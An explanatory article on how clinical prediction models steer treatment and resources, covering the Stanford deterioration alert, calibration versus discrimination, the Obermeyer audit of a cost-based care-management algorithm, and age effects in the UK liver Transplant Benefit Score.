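# Clinical prognostic models as optimisation targets: what happens when predicted outcomes drive treatment and resources

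## How a predicted outcome becomes a medical decision

A prognostic model is a formula or machine-learning system that estimates a patient's chance of a future outcome from data already in the record. Hospitals use these models to estimate patients' risk of dying, deteriorating on the ward or being readmitted after discharge. Transplant services use them to rank candidates for an organ, and insurers use them to forecast costs and lengths of stay. The estimates then help determine who gets a treatment, a bed, a nurse's attention or a donor liver.

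Researchers usually judge a model by how well its predictions match what happened to past patients. But van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) point out in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that bringing a model into treatment decisions is itself an intervention. A model that is accurate in a validation study can still fail to help patients, or harm them, once staff act on its predictions.

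### From the patient record to the alert

Stanford Hospital in California runs an alert for ward patients who may be about to get worse. It uses the Epic Deterioration Index, a model from the electronic health records company Epic Systems that hundreds of hospitals use. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps. Every 15 minutes, the software takes the latest values of 31 clinical measures for each inpatient. A logistic regression weights the measures, adds them up and converts the sum into a score from 0 to 100.

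The target variable is the recorded outcome that developers train a model to predict. Here it is any one of four events: transfer to intensive care, a cardiac arrest call, a call to the rapid response team (critical-care staff who come to the bedside) or death. Two of these are staff decisions, so a patient who needs intensive care when every bed is full may not be counted as a transfer. The target is therefore a proxy, a recorded outcome that stands in for something important that nobody records directly, in this case becoming dangerously ill.

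Before using the alert, the Stanford team tested the model on 6,232 hospital stays from early 2020. Clinicians wanted time to act on a warning, so the team measured how well the score predicted an intensive care transfer or rapid response call 6 to 18 hours ahead. The vendor's own tests had not required a gap between the score and the event. One of these events occurred in 152 stays (2.4%). The team then set the alert threshold, the score above which the model triggers an action, at 65. At that threshold, the alert caught 20% of the events (its sensitivity), and 20% of the alerts were followed by an event (its positive predictive value). The alert therefore flagged about 150 stays, of which about 30 went on to an event and 120 did not, and it missed about 120 other events.

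When a patient's score passes 65, the doctor gets a message that patients like this one have a "1 in 5 chance" of needing the rapid response team or intensive care within 6 to 18 hours. That 20% is an average for everyone above the threshold. The team behind the alert hid individual scores because it thought the model didn't rank patients well enough for staff to read an 80 as worse than a 70. The doctor checks whether the alert makes sense, meets briefly with the rest of the care team and works through a checklist: the likely cause, vital signs, oxygen, intravenous access, the patient's resuscitation status, any change in care and what to do if the patient gets worse. The instructions asked staff to consider preventive measures but left the choice of action to them, according to Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting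 Clinical Deterioration*.

Stanford picked 65 because it gave the best combination of sensitivity and positive predictive value. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, argue that statistics of this kind cannot settle a threshold, which ought to reflect the consequences of acting. If the model's risks are reliable, the threshold should be

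harm / (harm + benefit),

where harm is the cost of acting on a patient who did not need it and benefit is the gain from acting on one who did. Their example is a model for ovarian cancer. If finding one cancer is worth 16 unnecessary operations, surgeons should operate above a risk of 1/(1 + 16), or about 6%. The threshold that produced the fewest misclassified patients in their data was 31%, but that rule treats a missed cancer and a needless operation as equally bad, and few patients would agree.

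### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination and calibration describe how well a model predicts. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients by risk. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a random patient with the outcome scores above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC in the Stanford test was 0.70. Calibration is how closely predicted risk matches observed risk. If a model gives 100 patients a risk of 20%, about 20 of them should have the outcome.

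A model can have one without the other. Consider five invented ward patients, two of whom deteriorate.

| Patient | Deteriorates | Estimated risk | Same risk, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 30% | 60% |
| B | no | 20% | 40% |
| C | yes | 10% | 20% |
| D | no | 8% | 16% |
| E | no | 5% | 10% |

There are six ways to pair a patient who deteriorates with one who does not. Patient A ranks above B, D and E, and patient C ranks above D and E but not B. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. Doubling every risk doesn't change the order, so the AUROC stays the same. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) gives the general rule that any strictly increasing transformation of a score leaves the AUROC unchanged. But with an alert threshold of 15%, two patients are flagged using the original risks and four using the doubled risks. If the original risks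 were right, staff who rely on the doubled ones will expect twice as many deteriorations as will happen.

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models for the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, which other researchers had tested on 2 million patients. QRISK2-2011 had an AUROC of 0.771 and good calibration. A version of the older Framingham model had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.776, but overestimated risk. If doctors treated men aged 35 to 74 whose predicted risk was at least 20%, they would treat 110 of every 1,000 using QRISK2-2011 and 206 using the Framingham version. Choosing the model with the higher AUROC would therefore nearly double the number of men selected for treatment. Reviews have repeatedly found that researchers report calibration far less often than discrimination.

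Some scores have only two levels, such as flagged and not flagged. For these there is a shortcut:

AUROC = 0.5 + (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) / 2.

The AUROC of a yes-or-no flag is 0.5 + (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)/2. The true-positive rate is the sensitivity, and the false-positive rate is the share of patients without the outcome who are flagged. The formula comes from comparing a random patient who has the outcome with a random patient who doesn't. The ranking is right if only the first is flagged, wrong if only the second is, and a tie, worth half a point, if both or neither are. The AUROC is the probability of a right ranking plus half the probability of a tie, which simplifies to the formula. At Stanford, the alert flagged a fifth of the stays with an event and roughly 120 of the 6,080 without one, or 2%. Its AUROC is therefore about 0.5 + (0.20 − 0.02)/2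 = 0.59, well below the full score's 0.70. Turning a score into an alert loses ranking information, and a published AUROC often describes the score rather than the alert that staff see.

### Risk and treatment benefit

Treatment benefit is the difference between a patient's expected outcomes with and without a treatment. When the outcome is a bad event, the benefit is the reduction in risk. Suppose one patient has a 40% risk of dying without a drug and 38% with it, and another has a 15% risk without it and 5% with it. The second patient gains five times as much from the drug, a reduction of 10 percentage points compared with 2, even though the first is far more likely to die.

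Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, sets out the choice formally. A clinician can watch a patient (option A) or treat aggressively (option B). Write P(A) and P(B) for the chance of illness under each option, and u for the value to the patient of each possible result. The expected value of option A is

P(A) × u(ill, A) + [1 − P(A)] × u(well, A),

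and likewise for B. The better option is the one with the higher expected value. The comparison needs two risks, one for each option, and an ordinary prognostic model supplies one at most.

A single risk is enough to decide on treatment in two special cases. In the first, treatment always prevents the illness, so P(B) is zero. Suppose staying well without treatment is worth 100, staying well with the treatment's side effects is worth 95, and falling ill untreated is worth 50. Treatment lowers the value of the outcome by 5 for a patient who would have stayed well and raises it by 45 for one who would have fallen ill. By the harm-and-benefit rule for thresholds, it is therefore worthwhile above a risk of 5/(5 + 45), or 10%. In the second case, treatment makes the illness milder but doesn't change the chance of getting it. Much of medicine fits neither case; the Stanford huddle, for example,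 presumably prevents some transfers to intensive care and not others, and a score for the risk of transfer doesn't show which.

The single risk that a model supplies is often neither P(A) nor P(B), because past patients received whatever care their doctors chose. A model that ignores treatment therefore predicts what *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) calls risk "under current care". British general practitioners use one such model, QRISK3, to decide who should start statins. Its developers did not account for statins that patients started during follow-up, so someone may look low-risk because similar people later took statins. That would be a poor reason not to prescribe them.

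Deciding whether to treat a patient calls for a prediction under intervention, which estimates the outcome if staff gave or withheld the treatment. This requires a randomised trial or careful causal assumptions, and adding treatment to a model as another input is not enough. Van Geloven and colleagues give the example of a New Zealand model built on data from more than 400,000 people. For a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure drugs, it predicts a five-year cardiovascular risk of 11%. If the entry is changed to say that she takes no such drugs, the predicted risk drops to 8%. This does not mean that stopping the drugs would lower her risk. Doctors had most likely prescribed them to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raised their risk and which the model did not include. Studying only patients who had the treatment does not solve the problem either. A review of models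 for ECMO, a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs, found 58 studies, all restricted to patients already on the machine, yet the stated main purpose of 11 of them was to inform the decision to start ECMO.

Treating the highest-risk patients can still be reasonable. If a drug cuts everyone's risk by a quarter, a patient at 40% gains 10 percentage points and a patient at 8% gains only 2, so ranking patients by risk gives the same order as ranking them by benefit. The evidence on how often treatments work this way is mixed. *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) reports a re-analysis of a large trial of intensive blood pressure control. Treatment lowered cardiovascular risk by an average of 1.65 percentage points among people selected by the usual rule, a systolic pressure of 130 or more, and by 9.36 points among people selected for their estimated benefit. A modelling study of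 statins in China, *Absolute risk-based versus individualized benefit approaches for determining statin eligibility*, found a much smaller gap. To prevent one event, doctors would have to treat 33 people who were high-risk but not high-benefit, 26 who were high-benefit but not high-risk, or 22 who were both.

Both of those comparisons are calculations from existing data, but *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) compared the two rankings in practice. It covered 9,266 patients in Washington State on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, all in the top 30% for predicted risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay. One group of clinics kept contacting patients in order of risk, while another switched to the order of predicted benefit from the programme. The switch was associated with 92.4 fewer emergency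 visits and hospital stays per 1,000 member-months (95% confidence interval 72 to 113). The clinics were not assigned at random, and several of the authors work for the company that runs the programme, which are reasons for some caution about the size of the effect. The paper's example of the problem is still convincing: a comatose patient on a ventilator has very high predicted costs but almost nothing to gain from a care coordinator's phone call.

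A service may still choose to put the people in greatest danger first. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) acknowledges that there can be strong moral reasons to do so even where another order would produce more total benefit. This is a choice about fairness that someone has to make openly, because ranking people by risk score gives priority to those in greatest danger even if nobody has decided that it should.

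### When the prediction becomes the target

A predicted outcome becomes an optimisation target when a service gives its places to the patients with the highest scores, or when managers judge staff by the predicted quantity. Either practice serves patients only as far as the number matches what is good for them. If a ward sends its one outreach nurse to the ten patients with the highest scores, she sees those most likely to have a recorded event, who may not be the ten she could help most. If a hospital rewarded its wards for fewer transfers to intensive care, the quickest way for a ward to improve would be to keep patients back, including some who needed intensive care.

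The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Emergency departments provide an example that doesn't involve prediction. *When Metrics Replace Values* (Chhabra, 2026) describes how the share of patients who leave before seeing a clinician began as a rough sign of crowding and was later tied to payment and public reporting. Departments then put clinicians in the waiting room to give quick first assessments, and some hurried patients with minor complaints through ahead of sicker ones. The share fell, but patients' outcomes did not always improve. However, *Beyond Targets*, a commentary on New Zealand's six-hour limit for emergency department stays, notes that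 research on the perverse effects of targets also found real improvements.

Three problems can separate a good prediction from a good decision. First, the model may predict a proxy, such as transfer to intensive care instead of dangerous illness, or next year's cost instead of need. Second, high risk doesn't mean that treatment will help, since the patient most likely to die may be one whom no available treatment can save. Third, acting on a prediction can change how accurate it appears. Suppose that 20 of 100 flagged patients would have deteriorated under the old routine and that the response to the alert prevents half of those cases. Ten deteriorate, and the model now appears to overestimate risk twofold because the alert worked. If doctors instead withhold an effective treatment from patients with a poor forecast, more of those patients die and the forecast looks accurate. Van Amsterdam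 and colleagues prove that a model can harm patients in this way while its AUROC stays the same or even rises.

Closing one gap leaves the others open. For example, death is one of the least ambiguous target variables in medicine, but doctors can't tell from a well-calibrated prediction of death whom an operation would save.

These three gaps do not depend on how complicated the model is. Many of these tools are ordinary regressions, like the Epic index, and some are simpler still. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* describes NEWS2, the standard ward score across the National Health Service in England, as a points system for vital signs based on expert opinion. Two Australian hospitals in *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* use a similar score, running from 0 to 8 or more. Staff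 observe patients more often at low scores and call the emergency team at high ones. A neural network might rank the same patients better, but it would have the same gaps if its developers trained it on the same outcomes, in patients who had received the same care.

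## Predicted cost used to choose patients for extra care

Many US health systems and insurers run "high-risk care management" programmes for people with complicated illnesses. The programmes provide dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating treatment. Places are expensive, so the organisations use commercial software to help decide who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these tools, which scored patients by their predicted cost. The study found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because the US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones.

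At the hospital in the study, the software scored each patient using the previous year's insurance claims. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. It referred patients above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who received background information and considered whether the programme would help. By industry estimates, health organisations apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

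### Why developers predicted cost

A care management programme should go to the patients it would help most. Finding them requires a prediction under intervention, which is difficult, so health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. That assumption is open to question, but it reduces the problem to predicting need. Insurers' databases don't record need, so developers have to choose a recorded variable to stand in for it.

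Predicting cost was a reasonable choice because sicker people generally use more care, so cost and need are highly correlated. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer explained that cost summarises a person's health needs efficiently, appears in many data sets and requires no data cleaning. The programmes also aim partly to save money. Predicting cost was standard in the industry, and when the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged them by how accurately they did so.

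Total cost was an imperfect target even for saving money. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care management saves money mainly by preventing sudden deteriorations that lead to very expensive hospital care, but it increases spending on primary care and help at home.

### Comparing patients with the same score

The audit covered primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. All were insured, 71% commercially and the rest through Medicare, the public programme mainly for older people. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, and the patients' later costs and health. Outsiders rarely get such data for a commercial product.

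Their test asks whether a given score means the same thing for both groups. Write R for the score and Y for an outcome that the score is supposed to reflect. The score is unbiased with respect to Y if, at every value of R,

average Y among Black patients = average Y among white patients.

The researchers compared calibration between groups twice, once with cost as Y and once with health, because the result depends on the choice of Y.

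| Outcome at the same score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Black and White patients with the same risk score have similar costs, differing by 3% at the median score and 4% near the top. But at the score that triggers automatic enrolment, Black patients have 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. A developer who checked the algorithm only against cost, its target variable, would have found almost nothing wrong.

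A count of diagnoses is a crude measure of health, so the researchers also looked at laboratory results and vital signs. At the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was higher by 5.7 mmHg and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, by 0.6 percentage points. Using results from other studies, the researchers calculated that gaps of this size imply differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30% respectively. The programme might have distorted the comparison by improving the health of high scorers, but the researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect.

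### How unequal access enters the ranking

The process begins when patients don't get the care they need. Even insured patients may lack transport, be unable to leave work or children, or distrust the health system, and doctors may treat them differently. In a randomised trial in Oakland that Obermeyer and colleagues cite, Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black. At the audited hospital, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Matching patients on their specific illnesses narrowed the gap to $1,144. Black patients also had lower spending on surgery and specialists, and higher spending on emergency visits and dialysis.

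On average, the hospital's Black patients had 58% more active chronic conditions than its white patients (1.90 against 1.20), but their costs were only 12% higher and they made fewer outpatient visits.

The model then learned these spending patterns accurately. Its developers had excluded race from the inputs, but this did not prevent the problem. The inputs included diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed past costs, all taken from insurance claims, and a visit that a patient never makes produces no claim. Two equally sick people can therefore have different input data even when race is excluded.

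Suppose a hospital ranks patients by predicted cost, and each chronic condition leads to $2,500 of spending a year for white patients and $2,000 for Black patients. An accurate model gives the same score to a white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five, because both will cost $10,000. If the cut-off for the programme is $10,000, both get in, but a Black patient with four conditions does not, because their predicted cost is $8,000. Improving the model's accuracy wouldn't help, because that prediction is already correct.

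### Retraining on other targets

The audit's most quoted result is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The simulation measures how far the ranking was from equal treatment at the margin. It doesn't predict what a better model would achieve, because it uses patients' actual health, which no model has in advance, and only replaces white patients with Black ones.

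The retraining experiment is a better guide to that. The researchers trained three new models on the same data, again without race, changing only the target variable. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions active that year. They trained the models on two-thirds of the sample and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

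| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients among those selected. The selected group accounted for about 40% more of the chronic illness and about a quarter less of total spending, but almost the same share of avoidable costs, which the programme has the best chance of reducing. A hospital would therefore have lost very little of what it wanted from the programme by changing the target. All three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, so their overall accuracy was a poor guide to how much their patient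 lists would differ.

After their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer. The manufacturer repeated the test on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and confirmed that Black patients had more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores, an excess of 48,772 conditions. The two teams then kept the manufacturer's data and training process but replaced future cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The test used existing data, and the paper describes a better product as a goal for a future version. It doesn't report whether more Black patients entered programmes or became healthier as a result.

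### The manufacturer's reply

The paper does not name the product. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identifies it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group. On 25 October 2019, New York's financial services superintendent and health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive. They called on the company to either show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it.

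In a statement quoted by Morse in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, Optum welcomed the finding that its model was "highly predictive of cost", but called the researchers' conclusions, and the hospital's use of the model, "misleading". It said the cost model was only one of many pieces of information for choosing patients, and that the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient. UnitedHealth also pointed out that Impact Pro used more than 600 clinical measures to find gaps in care.

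The first part of this defence is true, but the accuracy on cost produced the bias on health. The audit had also tested the second part, because it recorded whom doctors enrolled. These patients made up 1.3% of the sample, and 19.2% of them were Black. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, 18.3% would have been Black, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If it had instead chosen the patients with the worst predicted health within the same score bands, 26.9% would have been Black, and the group would have had nearly twice as many chronic conditions. By these measures, the doctors' choices were hard to distinguish from random selection among patients with similar scores. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, and doctors may have had good reasons that a count of illnesses misses. Still, a hospital can't assume that a doctor's review will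 correct a biased list.

### Inputs, diagnoses and the limits of a better target

Obermeyer and his colleagues later reported in their *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (quoted in Manski's *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, 2021) that algorithms built to predict the wrong outcome are far more common than algorithms that predict the right one poorly for underserved groups. They advised examining the target variable rather than the inputs. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues make the same point about a score that counts only five years of survival in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*

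The choice of inputs also matters if a developer has to use a poor target. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) trained two models to predict future cost, using synthetic data that the audit team had released to imitate the original patient records. The larger model used 150 inputs covering demographics, current health and past spending, and the smaller one used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients.

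Extra data can make a model trained on spending better at predicting cost but worse at predicting need. Suppose that, among otherwise similar patients, some item of data is associated with higher spending but with equal or lower need. The model will use that item to rank some patients higher than their need warrants. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, leaving such an item out makes the model better at predicting need. Their larger model included race, which Impact Pro does not, so their comparison doesn't show exactly how removing past costs would change Impact Pro.

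At least one vendor, the consulting firm Milliman, already left past costs out of its risk models and made limited use of procedure codes. It made both choices because it did not want a patient's score to rise when poor care, rather than illness, had led to too much treatment. In 2020, Milliman tested its scores for racial bias, using measures similar to those in the audit.

Predicting illness instead of cost is also difficult, because an illness appears in the record only after someone diagnoses it. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) examined a model that uses age, race or ethnicity, and body mass index to predict whether a doctor has diagnosed a person with diabetes. The model's scores understated the true risk of diabetes in every group, most of all among Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. The count of chronic conditions in the Obermeyer audit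 also relies on recorded diagnoses. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits, so doctors may have missed more of their illnesses. If so, the real health gap at equal scores was larger than the audit reported, and a model retrained on diagnoses would still miss part of it.

Even a perfect record of illness would only let a model predict risk under current care. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) points out that choosing a better recorded outcome can't fully solve this problem.

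### What care programmes predict now

Cost is still a common prediction target. Sheth and colleagues reported in 2026 that Medicaid care management programmes typically select about 3% to 5% of members, using scores that predict their costs or their use of emergency and hospital care.

Researchers have also worked on ways to spot a bad target before deploying a model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests AEquity, a metric that compares how readily a model can learn from different groups' data. Among patients classed as high-risk by total cost, the metric differed by 0.47 between Black and white patients (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52). The difference was not significant when chronic conditions defined the high-risk group (−0.04 to 0.16). Among lower-risk patients, however, all the racial differences were significant, so a target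 that works well for high-risk patients may not work for others.

The California Welfare and Institutions Code requires the state to reduce racial and other biases in the algorithms that assess risk among members of Medi-Cal, its Medicaid programme. The state must do this by weighing how ill people are against how much care they use, and by considering factors beyond cost and past use. Its Department of Health Care Services (DHCS) has since developed a statewide algorithm, which DHCS's *RSST Transparency Document* (2025) describes as a monthly method for finding members at risk of poor outcomes or of using too little essential care. According to DHCS's *About RSST*, most traditional models flag only people with high costs or high needs, while this one is also designed to find people who aren't using services they probably need. Low use of care can therefore be a reason to contact a sick person,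 whereas a cost model would give that person lower priority.

The Washington State programme that switched from predicted risk to predicted benefit went further by dropping the assumption that the people in greatest need gain most. Among patients eligible for both rankings, the top thirds overlapped by only 20.4%. Doctors who reviewed the lists found that the benefit ranking favoured people with newer diagnoses, denied prescriptions or recent social problems such as losing reliable access to food. Sheth and colleagues found no significant difference in the effect by race. The estimated reduction in emergency visits and hospital stays was 65 per 1,000 member-months for Black patients (95% confidence interval 15 to 114) and 106 for white patients (74 to 138), but these intervals are wide enough that there could be a real gap. Fewer visits and stays are still only a proxy for better health,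 because they can also result from people going without care.

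## The UK score that allocates donor livers

The UK's National Liver Offering Scheme ranks patients by predicted benefit instead of by risk or cost. NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that manages organ donation, launched it on 20 March 2018. When a liver becomes available, software predicts how long each suitable patient on the waiting list would live with that liver and without a transplant. The difference is the patient's Transplant Benefit Score (TBS), and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. Allen, Taylor and colleagues believe this is the first scheme to offer organs using a statistical prediction of benefit (*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, 2024).

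In principle, this deals with the problem that high risk doesn't mean high benefit. But the score gives patients aged 60 and over much higher priority than equally ill patients under 50, who have more years of life to gain. This is mainly because the score counts survival only up to five years.

### How the scheme offers a liver

Before 2018, livers went to transplant centres according to where the donor was, and each centre gave them to the patients it thought most in need. Doctors measured need with the UK End-stage Liver Disease score (UKELD), a formula based on a few blood results. Patients normally need a UKELD of at least 49 to join the waiting list.

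NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) set up a working group in November 2013 to compare other systems. According to NHSBT's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the group had to find the one with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list. The developers used the national transplant registry to build one model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. They then used a separate set of patients to simulate who would have received each liver if patients had been ranked by the first model, the second model or the difference between the two. Allen and colleagues report that ranking by the difference gave the best results.

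The score applies to only some livers. If the donor died after their heart stopped (donation after circulatory death), the liver goes to the local transplant centre, which chooses the patient itself. A liver from an adult donor who died by brain-death criteria goes through these steps:

1. NHSBT offers it to super-urgent patients, then to several small priority groups, such as people who also need a heart or lungs. If surgeons can split the liver, children and small adults come first for the smaller part.
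2. If the liver is still available, the software picks one of two national lists at random. It picks the main list, for chronic liver disease and liver cancer, 90% of the time. The other list is for "variant syndromes", which include severe, untreatable itching, and it ranks patients by waiting time.
3. On the main list, the software excludes anyone whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kg. It calculates a TBS for everyone else from 16 facts about the patient, including age and blood results, and six about the donor. Blood group also affects the order.
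4. The top patient's centre has 45 minutes to accept the liver for that patient. If it declines, the offer passes to the next patient.

In the scheme's first two years, NHS Blood and Transplant used the score to offer 68% of livers from donors after brain death. Its *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, which covers the period to September 2025, reports 2,389 livers transplanted through offers to named patients on the main list. There were 6,623 liver transplants from deceased donors over the same period, so most recipients got their liver by another route.

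### Why a five-year limit favours older patients

The score can be written as

TBS = expected days alive with the transplant − expected days alive without it,

with both terms counted over the next five years, or 1,826 days. The expected number of days is the sum of the patient's chances of being alive on each of those days. A patient who was certain to survive the whole period would get 1,826. A patient who is alive at the end adds nothing more to the total, whether they live for another day or another 40 years.

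A 2024 modelling study examined what this means for patients of different ages, using synthetic data and the records of patients assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh. Of these patients, 1,808 had complete data and were ill enough for the UK waiting list. Patients aged 25 to 49 and those aged 60 and over were equally ill by three standard measures, including UKELD (median 56 in both groups), but their predicted survival was very different.

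| Median prediction, over five years | Ages 25 to 49 | Ages 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Difference | 712 | 1,336 |

The older group's predicted benefit is 1.9 times the younger group's. The study's own median scores were 1,317 and 706, which give the same ratio. (They differ slightly from the table because the median of a set of differences is not exactly the difference between two medians.)

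The two groups' benefits differ by 624 days. The older patients' shorter survival without a transplant accounts for 598 of these days, and their slightly longer predicted survival with one accounts for only 26.

Survival after a transplant makes so little difference because of the five-year limit. About 85% of recipients live for at least five years, so almost everyone's prediction is close to the maximum. If the prediction with a transplant is about 1,600 days for everybody, then

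TBS ≈ 1,600 − expected days alive without a transplant,

and ranking patients by TBS is much the same as ranking them by how soon they would die without a new liver. Narayanan and colleagues reach the same conclusion and call it ironic, because the main argument for replacing the old system was that the new one would take survival after transplant into account.

The five-year limit also caps younger patients' scores. Even if a new liver guaranteed that a typical younger patient would survive all five years, the score would be 1,826 − 861 = 965, still far below the typical older patient's 1,336. To match the older patient, a younger one with the usual prospects after transplant would have to be so ill that their expected survival without a transplant was only about 237 days. The study found the same pattern in UKELD: some older patients with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for a transplant,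 could reach a score likely to bring an offer, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60. The American and Eurotransplant programmes, which the study used for comparison, did not prioritise patients by age.

### Counting a whole lifetime instead

The ranking reverses if the score counts all the years patients can expect to gain. Suppose the typical younger recipient lives 30 years after a transplant and the typical older one 12. These figures are invented, but the predictions without a transplant come from the table.

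| Invented example | Ages 25 to 49 | Ages 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Years alive with a transplant | 30.0 | 12.0 |
| Years alive without a transplant | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Difference | 27.6 | 11.3 |

The younger patient now gains about two and a half times as much as the older one. The estimates of survival without a transplant are still capped at five years, so they understate how long some younger patients would live. But the older patient would gain more only if the younger one could expect to live nearly 19 years without a transplant.

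Raising the limit to ten years might not change the order. If each patient in the example lives exactly as long as stated, a ten-year limit gives the younger patient a benefit of 7.6 years and the older one 9.3. Both would still be alive at the limit, so the score would still depend only on survival without a transplant. The younger patient moves ahead once the limit passes about 13.6 years. In reality some older recipients would die within ten years, so the younger patient would move ahead at a shorter limit, but the limit still has to be long enough for the score to include differences in survival after transplant.

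In 2015, three years before the launch, a patient group warned NHSBT that a five-year cap would underestimate the years that younger patients stood to gain. In the comments, quoted by Narayanan and colleagues, the group added that a long wait could damage a young person's chances of a career and a family. The developers had chosen five years because they had no data for a longer period. NHSBT kept the cap when it revised the models in 2022.

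### Predicting survival without a transplant

The model of survival without a transplant also has problems. The two age groups are equally ill according to UKELD, yet the model predicts that the younger patients would live more than three times as long without a new liver. Some difference is plausible, since older people are usually frailer. But this is a prediction under intervention, and the developers had to make it from the records of people who were waiting for a transplant and mostly got one.

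Under the current scheme, between 59% and 74% of each year's new adult patients have received a transplant within a year of joining the list. Their records cannot show how long they would have lived without one. Predictions for the later years therefore rely on the smaller number of people who were still waiting, who may have been less ill in ways the data don't capture. According to the 2024 study, biases in waiting-list data could make the benefit predictions inaccurate.

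The score failed most clearly for patients with liver cancer. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, simulated patients with chronic liver disease and then added liver cancer to each one without changing anything else. This lowered their chance of a liver offer, because the model predicted that patients with cancer would live longer without a transplant. A small tumour multiplied that predicted survival by a median of 2.08, a large one by 1.49 and multiple tumours by 2.07.

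A hypothetical patient who does not have cancer has 400 expected days without a transplant and 1,600 with one, which gives a score of 1,200. Adding a small tumour raises the expected days without a transplant to 832. If the expected days with a transplant stay the same, the score drops to 768, and the patient falls behind many people who do not have cancer.

Narayanan and colleagues trace the fault to the developers' use of separate sets of models for patients with and without cancer, based on different data. If the cancer patients in the data were younger or healthier in other respects, their models would predict longer survival. Nobody could see this from either set of regression coefficients alone, only by switching the same patient from one set of models to the other. A pneumonia model similarly underestimated the risk from asthma, because hospitals had given asthma patients more intensive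 care.

Patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score in its first three years. They were 1.58 times as likely as patients with chronic liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.06). This is evidence that the model overestimated how well they would do without a transplant, but the model also contributed to the difference, because patients with low scores wait longer and become more likely to get worse as they wait.

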